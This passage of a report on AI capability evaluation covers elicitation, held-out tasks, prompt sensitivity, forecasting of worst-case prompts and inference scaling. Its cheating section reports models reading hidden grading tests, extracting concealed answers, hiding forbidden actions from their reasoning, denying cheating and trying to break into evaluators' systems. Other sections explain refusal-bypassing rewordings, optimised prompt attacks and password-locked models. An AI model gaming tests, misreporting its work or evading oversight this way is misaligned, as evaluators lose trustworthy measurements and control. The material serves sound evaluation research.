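The result also depends on who sorts the failures. With 20 tasks, reclassifying one real failure as spurious raises the score by 5 points. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not tested whether the three types are natural groups. In its wider guide to such evaluations, METR warned that the procedure could underestimate a model, or overestimate it if evaluators called too many failures spurious. It hoped that a small, experienced team could finish the work within a month.

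METR applied the categories to 152 failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o and classified 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as trade-offs. The guidelines therefore allow an evaluator to count more than half of these failures as successes.

### Current practice

METR's recent evaluations focus on the time horizon, the measure it used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For the newer set of tasks described in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR replaced its own testing software with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

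METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe also consults a second agent, an adviser, before every action. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these scaffolds with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI offer their customers. Neither product seemed to beat METR's scaffolds, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

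This is fairly good evidence that METR missed little that an ordinary customer could get on similar tasks, since many customers use Claude Code and Codex. It is weaker evidence about what a determined specialist could get. Both products are general coding tools, whereas Naptime did well because its builders designed it for one kind of problem.

The UK AI Security Institute has written its own elicitation checklist, which it summarised in July 2025 in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers choose a baseline and a method of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep tuning data from leaking into the test. They record both failed and successful techniques, so that colleagues do not repeat the failed ones. They also look for glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try known prompting techniques that might raise the score.

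A checklist of this kind helps evaluators remember known techniques, but it can't supply new ones. The institute treats the more creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms, with a working group to coordinate them.

The institute also uses elicitation experiments to represent different attackers. Attackers differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, in whether they know the subject well enough to write a good prompt and judge the answer, and in how much computation they can afford. These differences correspond to the set E(T) defined earlier. An evaluator who records each scheme's score separately can report one figure for a novice with a chat window and another for a skilled programmer with a large budget.

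Both organisations rely on people reading what the model did. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how researchers searched 6,390 transcripts for refusals, faulty tool use and other problems that an average score does not show.

### Why the final test needs fresh tasks

As mentioned earlier, the best of many scores is partly luck, and the effect can be large. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 schemes on the same 50 tasks, and each scheme's true success rate is 40%. If the scores vary independently, the best one will be about 53% on average. The evaluator would seem to have found a 13-point improvement, even though all the schemes are equally good. In practice the effect would usually be smaller, because the schemes tend to fail on the same hard tasks.

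Evaluators can also overfit by tuning a scheme to the peculiarities of particular tasks. For example, if the model fails a task because it overlooked a configuration file, an evaluator may add a line about configuration files to the prompt. The score on that task will rise because the model now checks the file, but the line may be useless on other tasks.

Running the chosen scheme on tasks that played no part in the tuning corrects for both problems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government bodies including those of the UK, the US and the EU, treats failure to do this as among the commonest and most damaging mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks three ways:

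- 2 to 5 tasks for informal experiments
- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning
- 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluators do not look at until they have finished tuning

Holding back tasks makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator has 100 tasks and holds back 25, a final score of 40% on those 25 is uncertain by about 19 points either way, compared with about 10 points if all 100 counted. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says percentages for how many tasks to hold back are only a rule of thumb, and the absolute number usually matters more.

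METR's procedure lets evaluators correct failures they find on the test set, but mainly those whose fix would work on almost any task. Such a fix cannot be tailored to the test, so the procedure conflicts with this rule less than it seems to. Trade-offs are harder to handle because their fixes may suit only the task in question, and an evaluator who makes them at test time scores the model more generously.

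Overfitting can lower the final score as well as inflate it, so it is a problem even for evaluators who want an upper bound. A scaffold full of advice about the tuning tasks may do worse on new tasks than a plain scaffold would, and the evaluators would then underestimate the model. METR therefore suggests also testing a less heavily tuned version when the development score is much higher than the test score.

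An attacker who wants to break into one particular system can try every known scheme on it and needs only one to work. A single scheme's average score on fresh tasks can therefore be far below what the attacker could achieve. To cover this case, the evaluator can treat the whole search as one scheme, in which the model gets a series of prompts and scaffolds and succeeds if any of them works. The evaluator then measures this combined scheme on fresh tasks.

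### Memorised answers and cheating

A success on a test task is evidence of ability only if the model did the task in the way the evaluator intended. The model may, for instance, have seen the solution during training. METR recommends excluding a task when memorisation has significantly raised its score, but only if there is specific evidence of this beyond the high score itself. Such evidence could be that the model reproduces long passages of a published solution, writes a working program on the first try when the task normally takes rounds of debugging, or scores well while showing little understanding.

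METR asks for this evidence because a developer that wants a low score has a motive to dismiss successes. It is similarly cautious about dismissing successes that come from faulty tasks, and says evaluators should alter and rerun a task only if it has a clear bug or if people who repeat it now find it significantly easier than before.

Models can also cheat. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old transcripts and found models that had successfully cheated, for example by finding walkthroughs of capture-the-flag exercises online.

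METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows most clearly how much cheating can distort a result. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

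METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which gave the model an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating runs raised the estimate to 71 hours, but the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no runs left. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours.

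Counting cheating as success added little more than an hour to METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The highest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than twenty times the lowest, and it did not consider any of them a robust measurement. METR relied instead on the general trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art.

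None of these scoring rules gives a dependable bound on misuse. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. It is better to close the loophole and rerun the task, though that takes time and the model may find another one.

The UK institute's study looked for attempted cheating in cybersecurity tests. All five models cheated in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates from the institute's charts, which range from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more.

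These figures come from a language model that the institute used to monitor the transcripts. Researchers checked it against examples they had found by hand, but it may have missed cases, so the true rates could be higher. The figures also include failed attempts at cheating, so they do not show how much cheating would have raised a score.

Asking models whether they had cheated was unreliable because they did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning at all for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases. The UK AI Security Institute reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability scores, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected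 cheating has affected those scores.

Evaluators can prevent some cheating by cutting off internet access, isolating the test environment and scanning transcripts automatically. But real attackers have the internet and do not care whether a solution came from a walkthrough. If evaluators remove a resource that attackers would have, the score may be too low. It would be better to keep internet access and use new tasks with unpublished solutions, although the model may then attack systems outside the test.

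Cheating can also reveal a dangerous ability directly. In one of the institute's tests, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but the institute says it could have worked against weaker defences. The run would count as a failure in the final score, though it is relevant to what the model could do for an attacker.

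### Weak elicitation in academic papers

Academic researchers publish far more tests of language models than METR or the UK institute, and many of the academic tests involve little elicitation. *Frontier Lag*, the audit mentioned earlier, covers 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models. It compares the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using an index that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

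The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Most of the papers did not give the date of their tests, so the audit had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so the smaller figure may not be more accurate for the other papers.

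This gap measures the effect of model choice. For elicitation, the audit examined what the papers reported. Among papers on reasoning models that were available in full, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, a setting that can change the score considerably. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

Small weaknesses in a setup can compound. If nine features of a test, such as the tools, scaffold and prompt, each preserve 90% of the model's performance, and their effects are independent, only 39% remains. The audit offers this as an illustration and acknowledges that real effects interact, so good tools may make up for a poor prompt. Because the audit did not rerun any tests, it cannot show how many of the reported failures would have been successes with a stronger setup.

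## Whether results carry over to untested prompts

A good score on fresh tasks shows that an elicitation scheme works beyond the tasks the evaluator used for tuning, but not how the model would do if someone else put the same tasks to it differently. An evaluator may try a few dozen prompt formats (combinations of wording, layout and worked examples), whereas the users of a popular model will try millions.

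To conclude anything about untested formats, the evaluator has to assume that scores under the tested formats constrain scores under the rest. This is the regularity assumption, and stronger versions of it support stronger conclusions.

| Version | What the evaluator assumes | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Third parties' prompts come from the same distribution as the evaluator's | Roughly what share of later prompts will beat a given score |
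| Tail shape | The highest scores in that distribution also follow a curve of known shape | An estimate of the best score among a stated number of later prompts |
| Smoothness | Similar prompts get similar scores | A ceiling for every prompt close enough to a tested one |

Only smoothness gives a ceiling that holds however third parties choose their prompts. Suppose that one small change to a prompt moves the score by at most L points, and that every prompt T could write is at most r changes away from one the evaluator tested. If T can vary nothing but the prompt, then:

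reach(T) ≤ best(S) + L × r

L × r replaces the margin d in the dominance condition. If one change moves the score by at most 2 points (L = 2) and three changes are always enough (r = 3), the margin is 6 points.

### How often later prompts set a new record

Suppose an evaluator tests n prompts and users later send m more. The prompts are exchangeable if every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, as it is when they all come independently from one distribution. If no two scores tie, each of the n + m prompts is equally likely to have the highest score, so:

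the probability that the best prompt is among the later ones = m / (n + m)

If an evaluator tests 50 prompts and users later try a million, the chance that a user's prompt gets the best result is 1,000,000 / 1,000,050, or 99.995%. The evaluator would have to test as many prompts as all the users together to have an even chance of getting the best result. Each later prompt has a 1 in 51 chance of beating the evaluator's best, so about 19,600 of the million should do so.

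The calculation holds for any model and any task, but it does not show by how much the later prompts will beat the record. If every prompt scores between 40% and 42%, the new record will be at most two points higher. If one prompt in 100,000 raises the score to 90%, about ten users in a million will find it, while an evaluator with 50 prompts has a 0.05% chance of finding it. An evaluator who gets 50 scores of about 41% could be in either situation.

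More testing lowers the upper limit on the success rate slowly. The 300 failed prompts mentioned earlier showed that fewer than about one in a hundred would work, which still allows for 10,000 successes in a million. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million failures in a row. Sampling can therefore show that a dangerous result is uncommon, but without a further assumption about the highest scores, it can't bound the best result among many users.

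### How much the format matters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how scores change when only the prompt's formatting changes. They wrote rules for generating formats that have the same meaning but differ in punctuation, spacing, capitalization and the numbering of options. They then tested five open models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on 53 classification tasks, with ten random formats for each task.

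The median difference in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. In one task, which asked what kind of stereotype a passage contained, deleting the colons after two labels raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. For GPT-3.5, the median difference across 320 formats was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. An evaluator who happened to choose a middling format would miss the best accuracy by less than these differences.

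Sclar and colleagues also built chains of three prompt formats, each one small change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along each chain. If the three accuracy figures were in random order, this would happen a third of the time. It happened in 32.4% of chains on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the others, so an improvement from one change did not help predict the effect of the next. Noise may explain part of this, since each accuracy figure came from only 250 examples.

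Single changes to the prompt also often had large effects. When the model had to write its answer in the expected form, 24% of these changes moved accuracy by at least five points. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers, only 11% did. Some of the sensitivity therefore seems to have come from the model failing to answer in the right form, which METR would call a spurious failure and an evaluator could fix.

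Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so evaluators cannot simply reuse the best format from an earlier model. But they can search a limited list efficiently. For a task with 2,500 examples and 320 formats, a program that ran more tests on promising formats could estimate the difference between the best and worst formats to within two points after 5% of the full testing. Evaluators need no regularity assumption for formats on the list, but users can write formats that are not on it.

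These models are now old, and results for newer ones are more mixed. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, compared three prompts on 100 hard mathematics problems. One asked the model to think step by step. Another asked for the answer in JSON, a format that software can read, with a long list of required fields. The third asked for the same content as the JSON prompt, but in ordinary prose.

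| Accuracy on hard mathematics problems | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet and Haiku scored almost equally well when they could reason freely, but answering in JSON lowered Haiku's score by 36 points and Sonnet's by almost nothing. A model's score in one format was therefore a poor predictor of how much its score would change in another. Haiku lost accuracy mostly because it ran out of output tokens, whereas GPT-4o-mini's loss persisted even with four times the token limit. Letting the models reason first and convert the answer to JSON afterwards recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

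On easier problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points. Fan also cites another analysis that found no causal effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. But on competition mathematics, even Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven problems out of 133. This suggests that format matters most when a task is near the limit of a model's ability. Tests for dangerous capabilities are often near that limit, so an evaluator whose software requires rigidly structured answers may underestimate the model.

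Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, another unreviewed preprint, offers weaker evidence that the best prompt changes from model to model. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems when given a prompt with strict rules and 93 when simply asked to think step by step. GPT-5 did worse with the strict rules, solving 94.00% of 1,317 problems compared with 96.36% for the plain request. Khan ran each problem only once with each prompt. The preprint also dates the GPT-5 version to October 2024, ten months before GPT-5's release, so it is unclear which model Khan tested.

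### Small rewordings and refusals

Refusals can be much more sensitive to wording than accuracy is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used Grok-3 to reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to get around refusals. They then estimated how likely several small open models were to give a harmful answer to each version.

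The rewordings often changed this probability by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in 8 million. Rewording the question to ask about the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances" raised the estimate to 28%. This was the most harmful of the 25 versions. An estimate as low as 1 in 8 million is uncertain, because the researchers checked their method against samples of only 10,000 responses. But 28% is easy to confirm by sampling, and someone who tested only the original wording would have seen only refusals.

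This is strong evidence against smoothness for refusals, at least in small models. It is much weaker evidence about ability, because rewording the prompt presumably didn't change what the model knew. An evaluator with a helpful-only model can therefore avoid most of the problem. If the evaluation covers only the released model, one refusal shows little about what a user would get by rewording the request.

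### Forecasting the worst prompt

Even when the score of a single prompt is unpredictable, scores across a large population of prompts may follow a pattern. Engineers rely on a similar idea when they use a few decades of river levels to estimate the worst flood in a century. The mathematics behind this is extreme value theory, which describes how the largest of many random values behaves.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the theory to language models. Their method starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour of interest. Even a prompt that seems to fail may have a small p above zero. The method has four steps:

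1. Measure p for every prompt in the evaluation.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, plot the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line through these points and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the straight line is:

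log S(ψ) = aψ + b

In a deployment of n prompts, the worst should be at about the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The slope a is negative, so the forecast rises with n. The forecast assumes that the straight line describes the tail. The line is exact for some distributions and a good approximation to the tail of others, but extreme value theory does not guarantee it for every distribution.

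Write p as 10 to the power −k, so that a smaller k means a more dangerous prompt. The straight line implies that k shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts and finds that one in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001 (k = 4) and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001 (k = 3). Since k fell by a quarter, it should fall to 2.25 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and to about 1.69 for the worst of 100,000, which is a p of about 0.02. The worst of the 100,000 prompts is therefore forecast to work about once in fifty attempts, although no tested prompt worked more than about once in a thousand.

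Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. A helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 prompts for each subject. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, on two Claude models and their base versions. In most tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate.

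The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, because a forecast of 1% could then mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even large misses were small in absolute terms.

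In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time. The forecasts are useful as a warning, but they are too low a third of the time, so they need a safety margin before anyone uses them as an upper bound.

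### Where the forecasts fail

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method independently and got worse results. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and defined p as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the worst of 2,050 other prompts.

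Their preprint, also unreviewed, divides the forecast's error into parts. One comes from chance variation in which prompts the evaluator tests, and it usually makes the forecast too high when the line uses only ten scores. Another arises if the true tail bends away from the straight line, which may make the forecast too high or too low, depending on the direction of the bend.

A more serious error arises when users send a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model that had to keep a password secret. Of the prompts, 0.32% were attacks that a program had optimised against the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks (0.14 on average), while a deployment of 891 prompts contains about three. The line fitted to the evaluation set then describes only the ordinary prompts. A better curve would not solve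 this, because scores on common prompts may carry little information about scores on rare ones.

The forecast became less accurate when the evaluation prompts differed in kind from the later ones. Its squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the researchers drew the evaluation prompts from only the mildest kind and the later prompts from the other kinds. Evaluators who write their own prompts face this problem because they cannot know how closely those prompts resemble the ones future users will write. Jones and colleagues suggest using records of past use or a small trial release, although past users may not resemble future ones either.

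Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In their main experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. The training needs a safeguard because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without the safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from 11% to over 50%. The method might help a developer that keeps control of its model but offers less assurance about open weights, which outsiders can train further.

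Angell and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. So a population of prompts can be predictable even when a small rewording changes a single prompt's result enormously. But the test was easy, because the predicted set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and a random split would usually put rewordings of the same request in both.

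Angell and colleagues also address a practical weakness in the original forecasts, which mostly relied on the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence. Measuring the probability of any harmful answer normally takes thousands of responses per prompt. They instead sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweight the results to match the original. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples but requires access to the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), a preprint, proposes another way to estimate these probabilities and suggests using the estimates as inputs to the forecasts. More accurate inputs would reduce measurement error but wouldn't make up for a kind of prompt missing from the evaluation.

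### Why optimised search breaks the sampling picture

Jones and colleagues limited their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt. Real attackers can read a response, change the prompt and try again. These later prompts depend on earlier results, so they no longer come from the distribution the evaluator sampled.

An evaluator could test a million random prompts, find that none work, and still miss one that an attacker could find in 120 attempts. For example, if a prompt has 12 features with ten options each, there are a trillion combinations. If only one works, a million random attempts have about a one in a million chance of finding it. But an attacker who can tell when each feature is right needs at most 120 attempts, ten for each feature.

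People who hold the weights can automate such a search. The optimised attacks in the password experiment came from a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses the model's internal calculations to choose which parts of a prompt to change.

Searching for the best prompt is hardest when small changes give no clue about progress. If similar prompts get similar scores, the evaluator can more easily set a ceiling, but an attacker can also more easily find the best prompt. Sclar and colleagues concluded that searching prompt layouts in small steps would not work well because the scores were so irregular. Password-locked models, which researchers train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, are the extreme case. An evaluator who tests a thousand prompts without the password learns nothing about the score with it, and a nearly correct password may score no better than a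 random guess.

Some searches do amount to sampling. An attacker may have a language model generate thousands of prompts and keep the best, without using earlier results to guide later ones. Jones and colleagues tested whether forecasts could help such an attacker choose between two prompt-writing models, a cheap one and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts were correct in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often right. They were correct 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. Evaluators could use the same approach to compare the likely results of attackers with different budgets.

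Evaluators need to search for prompts that elicit the capability if attackers will adapt theirs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), a preprint, points out that an optimised search finds extreme failures without showing how likely they are under ordinary prompts. This limits its use for estimating accidents, but matters less for estimating what attackers can do, because they will search too. A greater problem is that the evaluator's search may get stuck or explore the wrong kind of prompt. A larger random sample does not help with this, so the evaluator still has to argue that the dominance condition holds.

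### Soft prompts

A model converts each token in its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An ordinary prompt can use only the vectors for tokens in the model's vocabulary. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that can take any values. An evaluator inserts these vectors into the input and trains them on examples of the target task, without changing the model's weights.

This matters for upper bounds because every text prompt of n tokens corresponds to one setting of n vectors. The best soft prompt of n vectors must therefore do at least as well on a given set of tasks as the best text prompt of n tokens. If training always found the best setting, an evaluator could cover every text prompt up to that length in one search, with a margin of zero.

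Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, an independent researcher's preprint, uses the number of vectors as a measure of how far a behaviour lies from a model's ordinary operation. Write L(M, D, n) for the model's error on tasks D with n trained vectors, and T for the largest acceptable error. (Here T is an error threshold, not a third party.) The conditional distance is:

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

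Nordby tested this on small models from the Pythia family. One task was to repeat a string of tokens indefinitely. With no soft prompt, the 410-million-parameter model had an error of 19.8 on strings of one token. A soft prompt of one trained vector cut this to 0.158, and four vectors cut it to 0.0003. For strings of nine tokens, 16 vectors left an error of 0.557, and 64 cut it to 0.0023. If the acceptable error is 0.01, the conditional distance is at most 4 for the short strings and at most 64 for the long ones. The longer strings needed more vectors, even though the underlying skill was much the same.

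A short distance is good evidence that a behaviour is easy to reach, but a long one may only mean that the training went badly. In another test, soft prompts slightly raised the same model's error in predicting ordinary text, from 2.64 to 2.66, and Nordby suspects that noisy or incomplete training was the cause. The preprint also claims that a model trained by gradient descent cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts. That seems too strong, because a gradient that can be calculated may still not lead to the right answer. For example, a hidden password might produce no useful signal until nearly all of it was correct.

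Soft prompts can also overestimate what users can do. API users normally can't submit vectors, and a soft prompt that works may have no equivalent in words. The vectors may also carry information from the training examples, so a good score does not prove that the model already had the ability. For dangerous tasks, the evaluator may lack suitable examples to train on. Soft prompts are most useful as a strong extra search by a developer or by testers with access to the weights. The evidence from small models doing simple tasks does not show how close soft prompts would come to a frontier model's true ceiling.

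### Formal limits on prompting

A proof that no prompt could elicit a given ability would remove the need for a regularity assumption. Two recent preprints, neither peer-reviewed, prove limits on prompting or on testing, but because of their assumptions, neither rules out every prompt.

*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats a prompt as a channel that carries limited information. If a family of tasks contains more information than the channel can carry, some different tasks will produce the same input. The model cannot tell them apart, so it must make errors on some of them, however capable it is. In the paper's example, a patient reports pain on a ten-point scale. All levels of pain within one-tenth of the range get the same number, so the differences between them cannot be recovered from it.

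The argument is sound for that example but gives little assurance against misuse. It concerns average error over a family of tasks, while an attacker usually wants to convey just one. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 16,600 bits, enough to distinguish far more tasks than anyone could list. The attacker can also add documents or answer the model's questions.

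Mguni and colleagues also prove that some error must remain if safety constraints exclude the answer the user wants. The result applies only if the constraints hold for every prompt, so a developer who used it to rule out misuse would be assuming that jailbreaks fail.

Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proves a limit on testing instead. Suppose an evaluator wants to reconstruct how a system responds across all the inputs it may meet, each weighted by how often it occurs. After m tests, the worst-case error is:

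½ × (1 − the combined probability of the m most common inputs)

If the 100 most common inputs make up 60% of use, the error after 100 tests could still be 0.2. If no single input has positive probability, as with a number drawn from a continuous range, the worst-case error stays at ½ after any finite number of tests, the same as with no testing.

Text prompts do not quite fit the continuous case, because there are only finitely many of any given length. But most long prompts are nearly unique, so even the most common ones make up a small share of the total, and the limit stays close to ½.

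The theorem is so pessimistic because it allows a system's response to one input to be unrelated to its response to any other. Real models are more regular, but to different degrees. In Fan's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores stayed within one point across three very different formats, while Claude Haiku 4.5's varied by 36 points. Evaluators therefore have to measure how much regularity they can assume for each model, using the kinds of prompts that third parties are likely to try.

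## How scores grow with the computation allowed

Even with a fixed prompt, a model's score depends on its inference compute, the computation it may use while working on a task. Evaluators usually count this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A limit on tokens, turns, time or money is part of the elicitation scheme, so a third party with a larger budget may beat the evaluator's score without any new techniques.

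### Ways to spend the computation

The simplest way to use more computation is to let one attempt run longer, so that the model can explore, notice mistakes and correct them. A long attempt eventually fills the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Compaction makes room by replacing the earlier part of the record with a summary written by the model. Neither method needs an outside judge of success, although a longer attempt helps more when the model can test its own work, such as by running code.

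A user can also restart the task many times, or let the model submit several answers within one attempt. As with Naptime's repeated runs, this helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. Without an automatic check, the user has to choose among conflicting answers.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much this choice can lower a score. They had the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each of 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% after 100 samples to 98.44% after 10,000. They then tried to pick out the right answers by taking the most common one, by using a second model to score them, or by combining the two. The largest gain from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Taking the most common answer fails when the model gives the right one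 only once in a thousand tries.

The model is old, and methods for selecting the right answer may have improved since. But an evaluator who counts a task as solved if any of the model's answers is right assumes that the third party can always identify a right answer. That assumption is cautious for an upper bound, though the bound may be dozens of points too high.

### The formula for repeated attempts

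If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A patient user will therefore probably get the task done, even though the model nearly always fails on a single attempt.

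The formula applies to a single task. It goes wrong when an evaluator puts in an average over many tasks, because the average hides how the chances are spread. All three of these invented test sets have an average score of 2% on a single attempt:

| Chance of success on each task | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% on every task | 2% | 87% |
| 4% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 2% | 49% |
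| 100% on 2% of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 2% | 2% |

In the last set, more attempts don't change the score. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so an uneven spread of p across tasks can only lower the average score. Putting the average p into the formula therefore gives a ceiling on the average score for the whole set. That ceiling is often very loose, and it doesn't limit the score on the easiest dangerous task in the set.

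On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of total failure is 13% after 100 attempts and 1.8% after 200. The average across many tasks can shrink more slowly because some tasks have very low chances of success. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a large set of tasks, the average share left unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is about 1% after 100 attempts and 0.5% after 200. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average share left unsolved falls as a power law when the distribution of success chances near zero also follows a power law and, under mild conditions, only then.

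Those tasks are the hardest for an evaluator to measure. If p is 0.1%, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 10,000 is almost certain to succeed. In Brown and colleagues' tests on competitive programming problems, a handful of samples would hardly have distinguished the small model Gemma-2B from the Pythia models. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000, whereas the Pythia models solved none with 10,000.

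### Longer attempts at cyberattacks

Evaluators used to have some reason to keep budgets small, because most models soon got stuck and wasted the extra tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported in March 2026 that newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation ran some of its private tests on leading models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction or something like it.

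AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These runs cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. An evaluator's expense comes from running many tasks many times, which an attacker with one target does not have to do.

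AISI could not separate the scaffold's contribution to the improvement from the model's, and it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely. It also warned that results from METR suggested the pattern might not hold for all software engineering.

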